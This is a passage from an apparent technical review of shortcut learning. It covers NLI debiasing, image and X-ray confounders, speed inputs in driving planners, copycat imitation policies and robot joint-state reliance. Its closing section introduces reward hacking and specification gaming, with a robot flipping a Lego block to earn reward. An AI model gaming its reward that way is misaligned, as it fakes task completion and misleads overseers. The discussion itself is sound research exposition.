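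The method works best when the cue and the rest of the input are independent for a given label. If the main network can detect when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong, it may learn to cancel that model's answer. In one such experiment, where the symbol was random, the network gave the label the symbol indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased network. Clark and colleagues fixed this by having the main network set the bias-only model's weight for each example, but this version reached only 64.0% on HANS.

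Both groups also note that the method effectively reduces the amount of training data, which matters more for weaker networks. When He and colleagues used the overlap-based model, the accuracy of a network that ignored word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI. The method can't help if the cue is right for every training example, because the main network then gets no gradient.

Another limitation is that designers have to know which shortcut to supply. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak model that learns the shortcuts without a list of suspect features. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used patterns from their own search. Their product of experts raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%.

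### A single pixel

Image networks also find shortcuts that nobody gives them as a separate feature. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The changed pixel had the same position and colour in every image of a class. The aim was to protect pictures from people who train networks on them without permission.

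Wu and colleagues chose the pixel for each class by trying all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours and picking the combination that changed the images in that class by a large and consistent amount. The altered training images looked almost the same to people, and a network trained on clean images still classified 99.5% of them correctly.

ResNet-18, a standard network, scored 94.0% on clean test images after training on clean images, but only 15.6% after training on the altered ones. Guessing would score 10%. To check what the network trained on altered images had learned, Wu and colleagues moved the pixel changes between images. Its answer matched the class of the pixel change 72.4% of the time, compared with 9.8% for a network trained on clean images.

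The pixel resembles the complete dictionary in Xu and Sarikaya's experiment, since it is always right in training and missing in the test, but here the network had to find the feature among 1,024 pixels. Even a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify clean images came to rely on the pixel after further training on the altered ones.

### Hospital records hidden in X-rays

In hospital data, designers may not know that a shortcut exists. For *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained networks on 17,587 X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

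A model predicting fractures from the image alone had an AUC of 0.78. Adding patient data raised the AUC to 0.86, and adding records of how the hospital had handled the case raised it to 0.91. A designer might conclude that the image model was decent and that the records improved it.

The image model seemed to depend on much of what was in the patient and hospital records, even though it wasn't given them. Badgeley and colleagues built a test set in which patients with and without fractures had similar patient data, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they balanced the hospital variables as well, it fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The images contained traces of the information in the records, and the network could identify the scanner model from an X-ray almost perfectly.

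Balancing the training data can reduce the shortcut learning that a balanced test set reveals. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) repeated the rarer combinations of diagnosis and confounder during training. In chest X-rays, for example, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. Rebalancing worked better when they also split the network's representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the confounder. This requires a record of the confounder for each training image, so information that designers don't give the network as input can still be useful for training it.

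### Which camera took the picture

Networks trained on ordinary photographs also learn traces of the equipment used to take them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, which turn images into representations for other systems to use. A simple linear classifier could predict camera details and image-processing settings well above chance from these representations alone.

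They traced this to correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football photographs tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Such correlations can be very weak. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association between an image's class and its JPEG compression settings was 0.047 in one version of the ImageNet collection and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to these traces, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

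A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its training images used that setting. The compression settings interfered more with recognising the image's content as the correlation grew stronger. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same correlation. The networks also became better at predicting the camera's make, although the experiment changed only compression.

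A representation can contain camera information without a later system depending on it. Stojnić and colleagues therefore also tested searches in which the matching photograph was taken with a different type of camera from the query. They compared performance when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query and when they came from a different type. For networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, the wrong candidates' camera type affected performance most when the training data had the strongest link between subject and camera settings.

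Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced networks' sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. In networks that were already trained, adding a layer that learned to hide compression settings reduced sensitivity to other traces as well. Removing the traces isn't always desirable, though, because they partly explain why some encoders are good at spotting AI-generated images.

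## Vehicle speed in driving planners

Designers of driving systems deliberately supply the car's speed, unlike the traces of camera settings that networks pick up unprompted, because speed largely determines where the car can be a few seconds later. But speed predicts how a human will drive over those seconds so well that a planner can score highly while making little use of its cameras.

A planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car should go. In an end-to-end system, a single network takes images from cameras around the car and outputs a path, usually a series of positions over the next three seconds. Two well-known systems, UniAD and VAD, first turn the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of features laid out like a map around the car. Other parts of the network find vehicles and lane lines in this grid, and the last module plans the path. Researchers call the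 controlled car the ego vehicle, and they call its speed, acceleration and turning rate its ego status. Many designers feed the ego status to the last module.

Open-loop scoring compares the planned path with a human driver's recorded path. The main score is the path error, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. The planner never moves the car, so if it steers towards the kerb, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position. In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

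For years, most open-loop tests used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. A car going straight at a steady 10 metres per second travels 30 metres in three seconds, and a planner can calculate that from the car's speed without using images.

### Planners without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network called AD-MLP with 21 numbers as input: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. AD-MLP had an average path error of 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819.

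The error was 0.97 m with past positions alone. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding velocity to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command contains part of the answer, because it is "left" or "right" whenever the human driver moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and argued that the scoring was at fault.

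Zhai and colleagues used past positions and listed VAD as doing the same, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, argued that no existing camera-based method used them. They also objected that the positions came from a human driver and so could leak the answer. Their version, Ego-MLP, left out the past positions and still had an error of only 0.35 m, so the main result didn't depend on them.

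Li and colleagues scored every system with the same program. This matters because the published code for VAD and UniAD calculates these scores differently, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out. The table shows Li and colleagues' results, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds. They added the measure of road-edge crossings.

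| Planner | Where ego status enters | Path error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | No network | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no images | Whole network | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Bird's-eye view | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | Bird's-eye view and last module | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
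| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Bird's-eye view | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Bird's-eye view and last module | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP's only inputs are ego status and the driving command, so it is close to a feature-only baseline. It matched or beat both camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, on path error, even when they also had ego status. Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had larger path errors than a rule that continues straight at the current speed, although they crossed the road edge much less often.

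Designers can also give a planner the vehicle's speed without noticing. The standard versions of UniAD and VAD kept ego status out of the last module but used it in the component that builds the bird's-eye view. Removing it from that component raised VAD's path error from 0.72 m to 1.25 m, while the object detection score only fell from 51.7 to 51.5.

### Blank cameras and false speeds

Li and colleagues tested what a trained planner relied on by altering the inputs to the version of VAD that receives ego status in its last module. The detection score measures how well VAD finds objects around the car.

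| Change to the input | Path error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

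When given blank images, the planner VAD could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose by only 9 cm. Halving the speed it was given raised the error more than eightfold. Raising the speed by half produced almost the same error as halving it, and setting it to zero produced about twice as much. A planner that only multiplied speed by time would behave in much the same way.

A planner should respond to speed, because a slower car covers less ground in the same time. It is worrying, however, that the images did little to correct the false speed reading, even though they still showed the car's true motion.

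Li and colleagues also blanked the camera images for a version of VAD trained without ego status. Its path error rose from 1.25 m to 4.33 m and its collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%, so the same design relies heavily on its cameras when it has no speed reading. But some of the increase must come from losing all information about speed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much either planner used what the images show about the road and traffic.

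VAD's encoder detected objects about as well with ego status (45.5) as without it (45.1), so it was not undertrained in general. This is probably because VAD has separate training losses for detection and mapping. These losses kept the encoder learning, but they didn't make the last module use what the encoder had learned.

### What the averages hide

About 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, as is 87% of the part that Li and colleagues used for testing. A planner that performs well on straight roads can therefore score well overall even if it fails elsewhere.

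Blanking VAD's cameras increased path error by 24%, collisions by 64% and road-edge crossings by 50%. The rate of collisions within three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 test cases, so the cameras evidently prevented some crashes. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes the reported values as "almost unchanged" when perception is removed, which is fair for path error but not for safety.

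The rate of road-edge crossings can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues blanked the camera images for VAD without ego status, its overall crossing rate stayed at 3.8%. The rate rose from 9.1% to 17.6% in turns but fell from 3.1% to 1.7% on straight roads, because the planner mostly continued straight ahead. (The paper's table swaps the labels for turns and straight roads, but its text and the overall averages support this reading.) A false speed of zero also gives a low crossing rate, since a stationary car doesn't leave the road.

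Learning useful perception can even worsen a planner's main score, path error. Li and colleagues built a simple camera-based planner, BEV-Planner, and trained a second version that also had to map the road. Mapping reduced collisions in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but raised them on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91% and increased the overall path error from 0.55 m to 0.96 m. A designer choosing by path error would reject the version that was much safer in turns.

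### What the planner learned from the images

BEV-Planner is a better test of undertraining than VAD because its only training loss is on the planned path, so nothing else forces the encoder to learn about the road. Li and colleagues trained one version without ego status and another, BEV-Planner++, with ego status in both the bird's-eye view and the last module. They compared pictures of the two versions' internal features.

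Without ego status, the strongest activity was usually ahead of the car, but with it, the activity was mostly close to the car and often behind it. Training also converged much faster with ego status. Li and colleagues "speculate" that ego status removed the need to extract information from the images, and infer that BEV-Planner++ learned almost nothing useful from them.

The pictures are weak evidence for this. They cover a few scenes, and the useful information may not be where a network's features are strongest. Li and colleagues didn't measure what the features contained or train a new planner on them.

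The scores are stronger evidence. BEV-Planner++ had the same 0.35 m path error as Ego-MLP, about the same collision rate (0.34% against 0.37%) and slightly more road-edge crossings (3.16% against 2.93%), so adding images to ego status brought no clear gain. Yet the version without ego status reached a path error of 0.55 m, so the design could learn a good deal from images. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly learned the harder features only when the easy one was missing. BEV-Planner++ probably did rely on ego status instead of learning to use the images, but two planners can have the same average scores and still use different information.

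BEV-Planner's loss is the absolute difference between planned and recorded positions, and its gradient stays the same size however small the error becomes. The shrinking gradient of the logistic loss therefore can't be the explanation here. Once the planner can predict most of the path from speed, much of the remaining error is small variation in how people drive. Images probably don't predict that variation well, so the encoder's gradients from different examples would conflict and largely cancel out.

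### Scoring plans by simulation

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that addresses several of these problems. It started from a much larger set of recordings and removed scenes in which a car could do well by keeping the same speed and direction. This lowered that rule's score from 79% to 22%. It also based the driving command on the road layout instead of the human driver's future path.

NAVSIM simulates the planned path for four seconds and calculates

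score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC checks whether the car stays a safe time away from a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 92%, while any path that leaves the drivable area scores 0. A planner therefore loses no points just for driving differently from the human driver.

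The simulation is only partly closed-loop. The planner produces one path from a single real moment and can't revise it, and the other vehicles follow their recorded movements. In the benchmark's second version, NAVSIM v2, other vehicles react, and the planner must also plan from artificial views generated at positions the car might reach a few seconds later.

On the first version of the benchmark, a network given only ego status and a command scores 66.4, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, showed that a planner can still do very well without seeing current traffic. They replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the vehicles now present or the current state of the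 traffic lights.

The table compares the planner with cameras, with memories, and with neither. All three versions also receive ego status and a driving command.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, score | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop score | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

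Ego status helps explain the high scores on NAVSIM. When the planner with memories stopped at a red light, the speed and acceleration readings usually already showed that the human driver was braking. The memory indicated that there was a crossing ahead, and the planner only had to continue braking for four seconds. The planner also drove more cautiously, which avoided some collisions.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 simulated routes, each built around a difficult situation such as another car cutting in. The car starts from a standstill, so the planner can't infer what to do from its initial speed. Löwens and colleagues report that AD-MLP completed none of the routes successfully.

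Closed-loop scoring doesn't guarantee a demanding test. HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark, has mostly straight routes, and DrivoR scored 36.4% on it with cameras, 32.2% with memories and 29.1% with neither. Open-loop scores can be informative when the scenes are varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had the largest path error of the planners tested and succeeded on only 1% of closed-loop routes. Much of AD-MLP's success on nuScenes therefore seems to have come from the choice of recordings.

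### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Some designers have kept ego status but tried to limit its influence. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveAD, a planner with two branches. One branch plans from the scene without ego status, the other plans mainly from ego status, and a third part combines the two plans.

When Tang and colleagues halved the speed reading on nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's path error rose from 0.47 m to 2.41 m, while VAD's rose from 0.61 m to 3.05 m. AdaptiveAD's increase was about a fifth smaller, so its separate branch reduced reliance on the speed reading but did not remove it. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, raising the speed reading by half cut AdaptiveAD's success rate from 19.2% to 9.5% and VAD's from 16.9% to 7.3%, nearly the same drop in percentage points.

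The best evidence from real roads comes from *EponaX* (2026), in which Mingxiao Li, Zhijian Shu and colleagues at Horizon Robotics trained a camera-based planner with and without an input describing the car's current action. They then drove each version for one lap of a 20-kilometre route in Shanghai.

| Measure | With current action | Without |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 score | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| NAVSIM v2 score | 39.1 | 40.8 |
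| Successful starts from rest | 13.3% | 91.5% |
| Successful braking and avoidance | 3.4% | 48.0% |
| Interventions by the safety driver | 63 | 8 |

Giving the planner the vehicle's speed appeared to help slightly on NAVSIM v1. On the road, however, the planner with this input tended to continue whatever the car was already doing, even when traffic changed. The Horizon team left the input out of the final system, which instead infers the car's motion from successive images.

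Each version drove only one lap, and traffic varied between laps, but traffic alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 63 interventions to 8. Other design choices had similarly large effects that did not show up in the benchmarks. For example, letting the last module read every layer of the main network, instead of only the final one, reduced interventions from 76 to 9 but barely changed the NAVSIM scores.

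Another recent result seems to favour ego status. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that removing it from a planner built on a vision-language model lowered the NAVSIM score from 86.8 to 86.2, averaged over three training runs. Blurred images also hurt performance slightly more without ego status, which makes sense because blur does not affect a speed reading. But the gain from ego status is about the same size as the Horizon planner's gain on NAVSIM v1, and that planner went on to do badly on the road. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how the planner would start or brake in traffic.

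Whether ego status helps or harms a planner may depend on how the planner is trained. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared two training methods on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark based on real recordings. One was imitation learning, in which the planner learned to copy the human driver's action in each recorded situation. In the other, the planner drove in a simulator and earned more reward the closer it stayed to the human driver's position and speed.

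With imitation learning, adding ego status lowered a transformer's score from 61.25 to 54.76 and a simpler network's from 54.90 to 53.64. When the simpler network learned by driving in the simulator, adding ego status raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38.

This fits the idea that closed-loop training penalizes keeping the current speed. In a recording, keeping the current speed is nearly always close to what the driver did next. In the simulator, if the human driver brakes and the planner doesn't, the gap between them grows with every step and the planner loses reward. Canevaro and colleagues gave their planners maps and the positions of other vehicles instead of images, so it is still unclear whether this training would also make a camera-based planner learn more from its images.

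## Past actions and joint positions in policies that learn by imitation

Most of the driving planners above learned by imitation. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (a model that chooses actions) using each recorded moment as an example and the expert's action as its label.

Designers often give a policy recent motion or a robot's joint positions along with the camera images. Like a car's speed, these signals predict the expert's next action well because physical movement is smooth.

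### A car that never starts

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 10. The recording contains ten decisions a second, each either "brake" or "throttle", so the labels are 200 brakes followed by 100 throttles. A policy that repeats the previous action gets 298 of the last 299 decisions right, or 99.7%, while one that looks only at the light and misreads 5% of the images gets 95% right.

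On the road, the policy that copies its previous action starts out braking, so it keeps braking and never moves when the light turns green. The less accurate policy starts moving almost immediately.

The previous action in the recording came from a driver who had a good reason to brake, but in use it comes from the policy, so each mistake becomes part of the next input. The network also learns little about traffic lights from the recording, since learning to read them would correct only one prediction in 299.

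### Adding the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Researchers now usually call this mistake causal confusion.

They tested it on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other received either random noise instead of the number or the game screen without the symbol.

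Both networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The network that did not receive the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the one that did needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on recordings than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Collision counts varied a lot, so the distances are the clearer evidence.

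Statistics from the recordings may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two inputs that determined the current action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits with it.

De Haan and colleagues therefore let the policy act. They trained one network f on inputs X with random parts hidden:

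action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are visible, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The method then runs the policy with different choices of G and uses the rewards to estimate which inputs help. On MountainCar and Hopper, it found the right inputs within tens of runs. It requires a setting where bad choices are safe to try, so it is unsuitable for public roads.

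*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame distribution shift from feedback, rather than causal confusion, for these failures. In the braking example, both explanations seem right because the policy relies on the wrong signal and feedback makes that reliance harmful.

### Copycat policies

A network can also work out the previous action from successive observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues studied this in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), using six simulated robot tasks in which each observation contained joint positions but no velocities. The policy needs to know how fast the joints are moving, and it can work this out from two successive observations, but the same observations also reveal the last action.

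To detect copying, researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task. In Hopper, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot, HalfCheetah, never started moving from rest, much like a car that stays stopped when the light turns green.

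The table shows the average reward per run. "Remedy" refers to a method for removing information about the previous action.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
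| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks, so discarding the history would be a poor solution. The history contained both a shortcut and information that the policy could not get elsewhere.

The remedy trains an encoder E, a policy layer F and an opponent D together. The encoder turns the observations into a representation e, and the main part of the training objective is

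min over E and F, max over D: L(F(e), a_t) − α L(D(e, a_t), a_(t−1))

Here L measures prediction error, a_t is the expert's current action, and α sets the strength of the remedy. D learns to recover the previous action from e, while the encoder E learns to make this difficult. Consecutive actions have much in common, so D also receives the current action; otherwise, E would have to discard information that F needs. The full method also limits how much information e can carry.

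In Hopper, using only the adversary raised the reward from 293 to 683, but the error in predicting the expert's next action on test recordings also rose more than tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095. Wen and colleagues report that their method had not yet significantly improved performance on tasks with camera images.

### Past-motion dropout

Another option is to hide past motion in some training examples. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this in *ChauffeurNet* for a Waymo planner that learned from about 60 days of human driving. The planner's inputs were a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, and a trail of the car's positions over the past eight seconds.

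With this trail, a planner could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, so it would never begin to stop on its own. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased all of the trail except the current position in half of the training examples. Xu and Sarikaya used targeted dropout to hide name features for the same reason.

The final planner behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes with stop signs and 20 without them. But all five versions that Bansal and colleagues compared used the dropout, so how much the dropout helped is unknown.

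Dropout alone was not enough. In 20 scenes where the car started out of position on the approach to a curve, the version with only dropout never recovered. The final version, which also trained on artificially disturbed paths and had penalties for collisions and leaving the road, recovered every time. However, the dropout-only version had the lower open-loop error.

Later tests of dropout gave mixed results. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but less than their own method did. Wen and colleagues found that dropping the older observation lowered the reward in five of six tasks. This makes sense, since dropping that observation also hides the joint velocities.

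### Joint positions in robot policies

Robot arms measure their joint angles and gripper position. Roboticists call these readings proprioception, or the robot's state. Like a speed measurement, the state is an engineered feature that gives the policy useful information about the robot's body.

The state can also predict where the target is. As Malili (2026) explains in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's position indicates where the object must be. A policy that also receives a noisy reading of the object's position gives that reading a weight of

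α = V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the reading's noise and V is the variance of the error when the policy infers the position from the arm. If V is 1 and s² is 4, the reading gets a weight of only 0.2. In use, a constant error in the reading affected all 15 policies that passed the study's checks by more than α. This is presumably because the arm moved towards the wrong place, and its own position then agreed with the faulty reading.

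Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested the effect on real robots. They collected 300 demonstrations of a robot putting a pen in a holder, always on a table 80 cm high, and used them to fine-tune π0, a policy pretrained on a large collection of robot data. The table gives successes out of 30 attempts.

| Policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
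|---|---|---|---|
| With state | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With state, shifted by hand to match the table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With state, random errors of up to 5 cm added to its height in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Without state | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy with state failed completely when the table moved by 8 or 10 cm, although tests at the original height would have shown no difference. Correcting the height reading by hand restored perfect performance, so the camera images were good enough and the policy's reliance on absolute height caused the failure.

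Removing the state also helped when objects were moved sideways. When the pen holder was shifted by 5 or 10 cm, the success rate was 58% without state and 0% with it. When a whole-body robot had to fetch a bottle from a refrigerator that wasn't in its usual place, the success rate was 78% without state and 12% with it.

Removing the state input worked only when the policy expressed its actions as movements of the gripper relative to its current position. When the policy output absolute positions, absolute joint angles, or changes in joint angles, it failed at every new height and position even without state.

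Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, link such failures to training. For a squared-error loss, the gradient that reaches the image encoder contains the factor

2(â − a)

where â is the predicted action and a is the expert's. Once the state makes this difference small, the encoder learns little, as it did in the cosine example.

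Lu and colleagues found that policies given both images and the robot's state did 15.8% worse than policies given only images. To find out when the state hurt performance, they ran an image-only policy on an assembly task and let the policy with state take over for ten steps at a time. The takeovers hardly affected success while the arm continued a movement, but reduced it noticeably when the arm had to locate a part or start assembling. Reducing the gradient for the state at such moments during training produced policies that outperformed the image-only ones. Since these policies still used the state, this is good evidence that the problem lies partly in how training combines the inputs.

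### When joint positions help

State can help when a policy is used in conditions that resemble its training data. Yiren Zhao, Ziyang Chen and colleagues tested this in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), using π0.5, a successor to π0, in simulated kitchens. Without state, π0.5 succeeded in 54.6% of attempts at 45 simple tasks. Adding the current state in five different ways gave success rates between 55.7% and 57.7%, and only the largest gain was statistically clear.

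The benefit was greater for tasks with several steps. Without state, the policy succeeded 28.4% of the time on these tasks. Supplying the last eight states directly to the part of the network that generates actions raised this to 39.0%. Repeating the current state eight times gave only 30.8%, so the policy benefited from the recent motion. Much longer histories lowered performance, especially for knobs and switches.

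These results don't contradict the pen experiment, because Yiren Zhao and colleagues did not test a systematic shift such as a higher table. Most of their comparisons also used a single training run.

If the camera moves instead of the table, the state may be the more reliable input. *Adapt3R* (2025) reports this for three policy designs that build a three-dimensional view of the scene. Removing the state slightly improved success with familiar cameras, but after the largest camera change, one design succeeded 40% of the time without the state and 78% with it.

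*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) shows that joint positions can make up for not seeing the robot's arm, but not for losing the close-up view of the object. When the researchers removed most of the arm from the main camera view, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of attempts without joint positions and 63.3% with them. When they removed the object from the wrist camera view, it succeeded in 2.7% of attempts either way.

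*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that another policy without state had a success rate of only 2.0% on long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, even though its error on recordings barely changed. On the same kind of task, Juntu Zhao, Wenbo Lu and colleagues found that π0 scored 88.6% without state and 87.6% with it. Whether a robot needs its joint positions evidently depends on the policy as well as the task.

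### Separating the signal from narrow demonstrations

In the pen experiment, the state predicted the right action so well partly because the table was always the same height. Juntu Zhao and colleagues varied the height, collecting 30 demonstrations at each of ten heights from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy with state succeeded in only 12% of attempts at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the new range, so a wider range might have worked better. Still, the policy without state reached 98% with demonstrations at a single height.

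Removing the state did not solve every problem caused by narrow data. On a table 100 cm high, the policy without state always failed with an overhead camera and always succeeded without it. The overhead images are raw inputs, but they too looked different at the new height.

More varied demonstrations should do less to stop a policy from copying past actions than to stop it from relying on joint positions. Moving the table changes which joint positions go with which action, but consecutive actions usually stay similar when the setting changes. A careful driver, for example, brakes smoothly on any road. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes an extreme case, in which copying an input exactly reproduces part of the target action. More data can't remove that shortcut, because copying is the correct solution to the training problem.

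Narrow data can create shortcuts even without a supplied signal. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines many separate collections of robot demonstrations. When they asked three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead reached for a can of Coke, a task from a different collection.

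Each collection tends to have its own camera angles and tasks, so the angle can reveal the task. For two collections with no angles or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link as

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of angles and tasks within each collection, in bits. With one angle and one task per collection, C is 0 and the link is perfect, at 1. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

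The researchers confirmed the effect on a real robot by fine-tuning π0 on one task filmed from one angle and another task filmed from a second angle, then swapping the angles. The policy succeeded only 20% of the time, often ignoring the instruction and doing the task that matched the camera angle. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut.

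More varied training data helps only if it breaks the link between an irrelevant feature, such as camera angle, and the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

Designers can also train a policy to focus on the parts of the image that matter. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to mark the robot and the objects relevant to each task. During fine-tuning, an extra loss penalises the policy when its attention (the weight it gives each part of the image) differs from these marks. Once deployed, the policy receives the full image and doesn't need the marking network.

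Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on five real tasks, such as assembling a drawer and folding cloth, with 30 attempts per condition. When they added distracting objects or opened a cabinet door that had always been closed, average success was 27% with ordinary fine-tuning and 53% with the extra loss. In the original scenes, the extra loss raised average success from 60% to 69%. They needed people to label the relevant regions for the marking network, and the method does nothing to stop a policy from relying too much on its joint positions.

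## How far the comparison with reward hacking holds

Unlike behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to earn reward, a score that the designers' program computes from the policy's behaviour. Sometimes a policy scores highly without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Designers choose the reward because it usually correlates with what they want, which makes it a little like an engineered feature.

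### Definitions of reward hacking

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for the same problem and define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The policy learned to flip the red block upside down. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping earns about as much reward as stacking and is easier.

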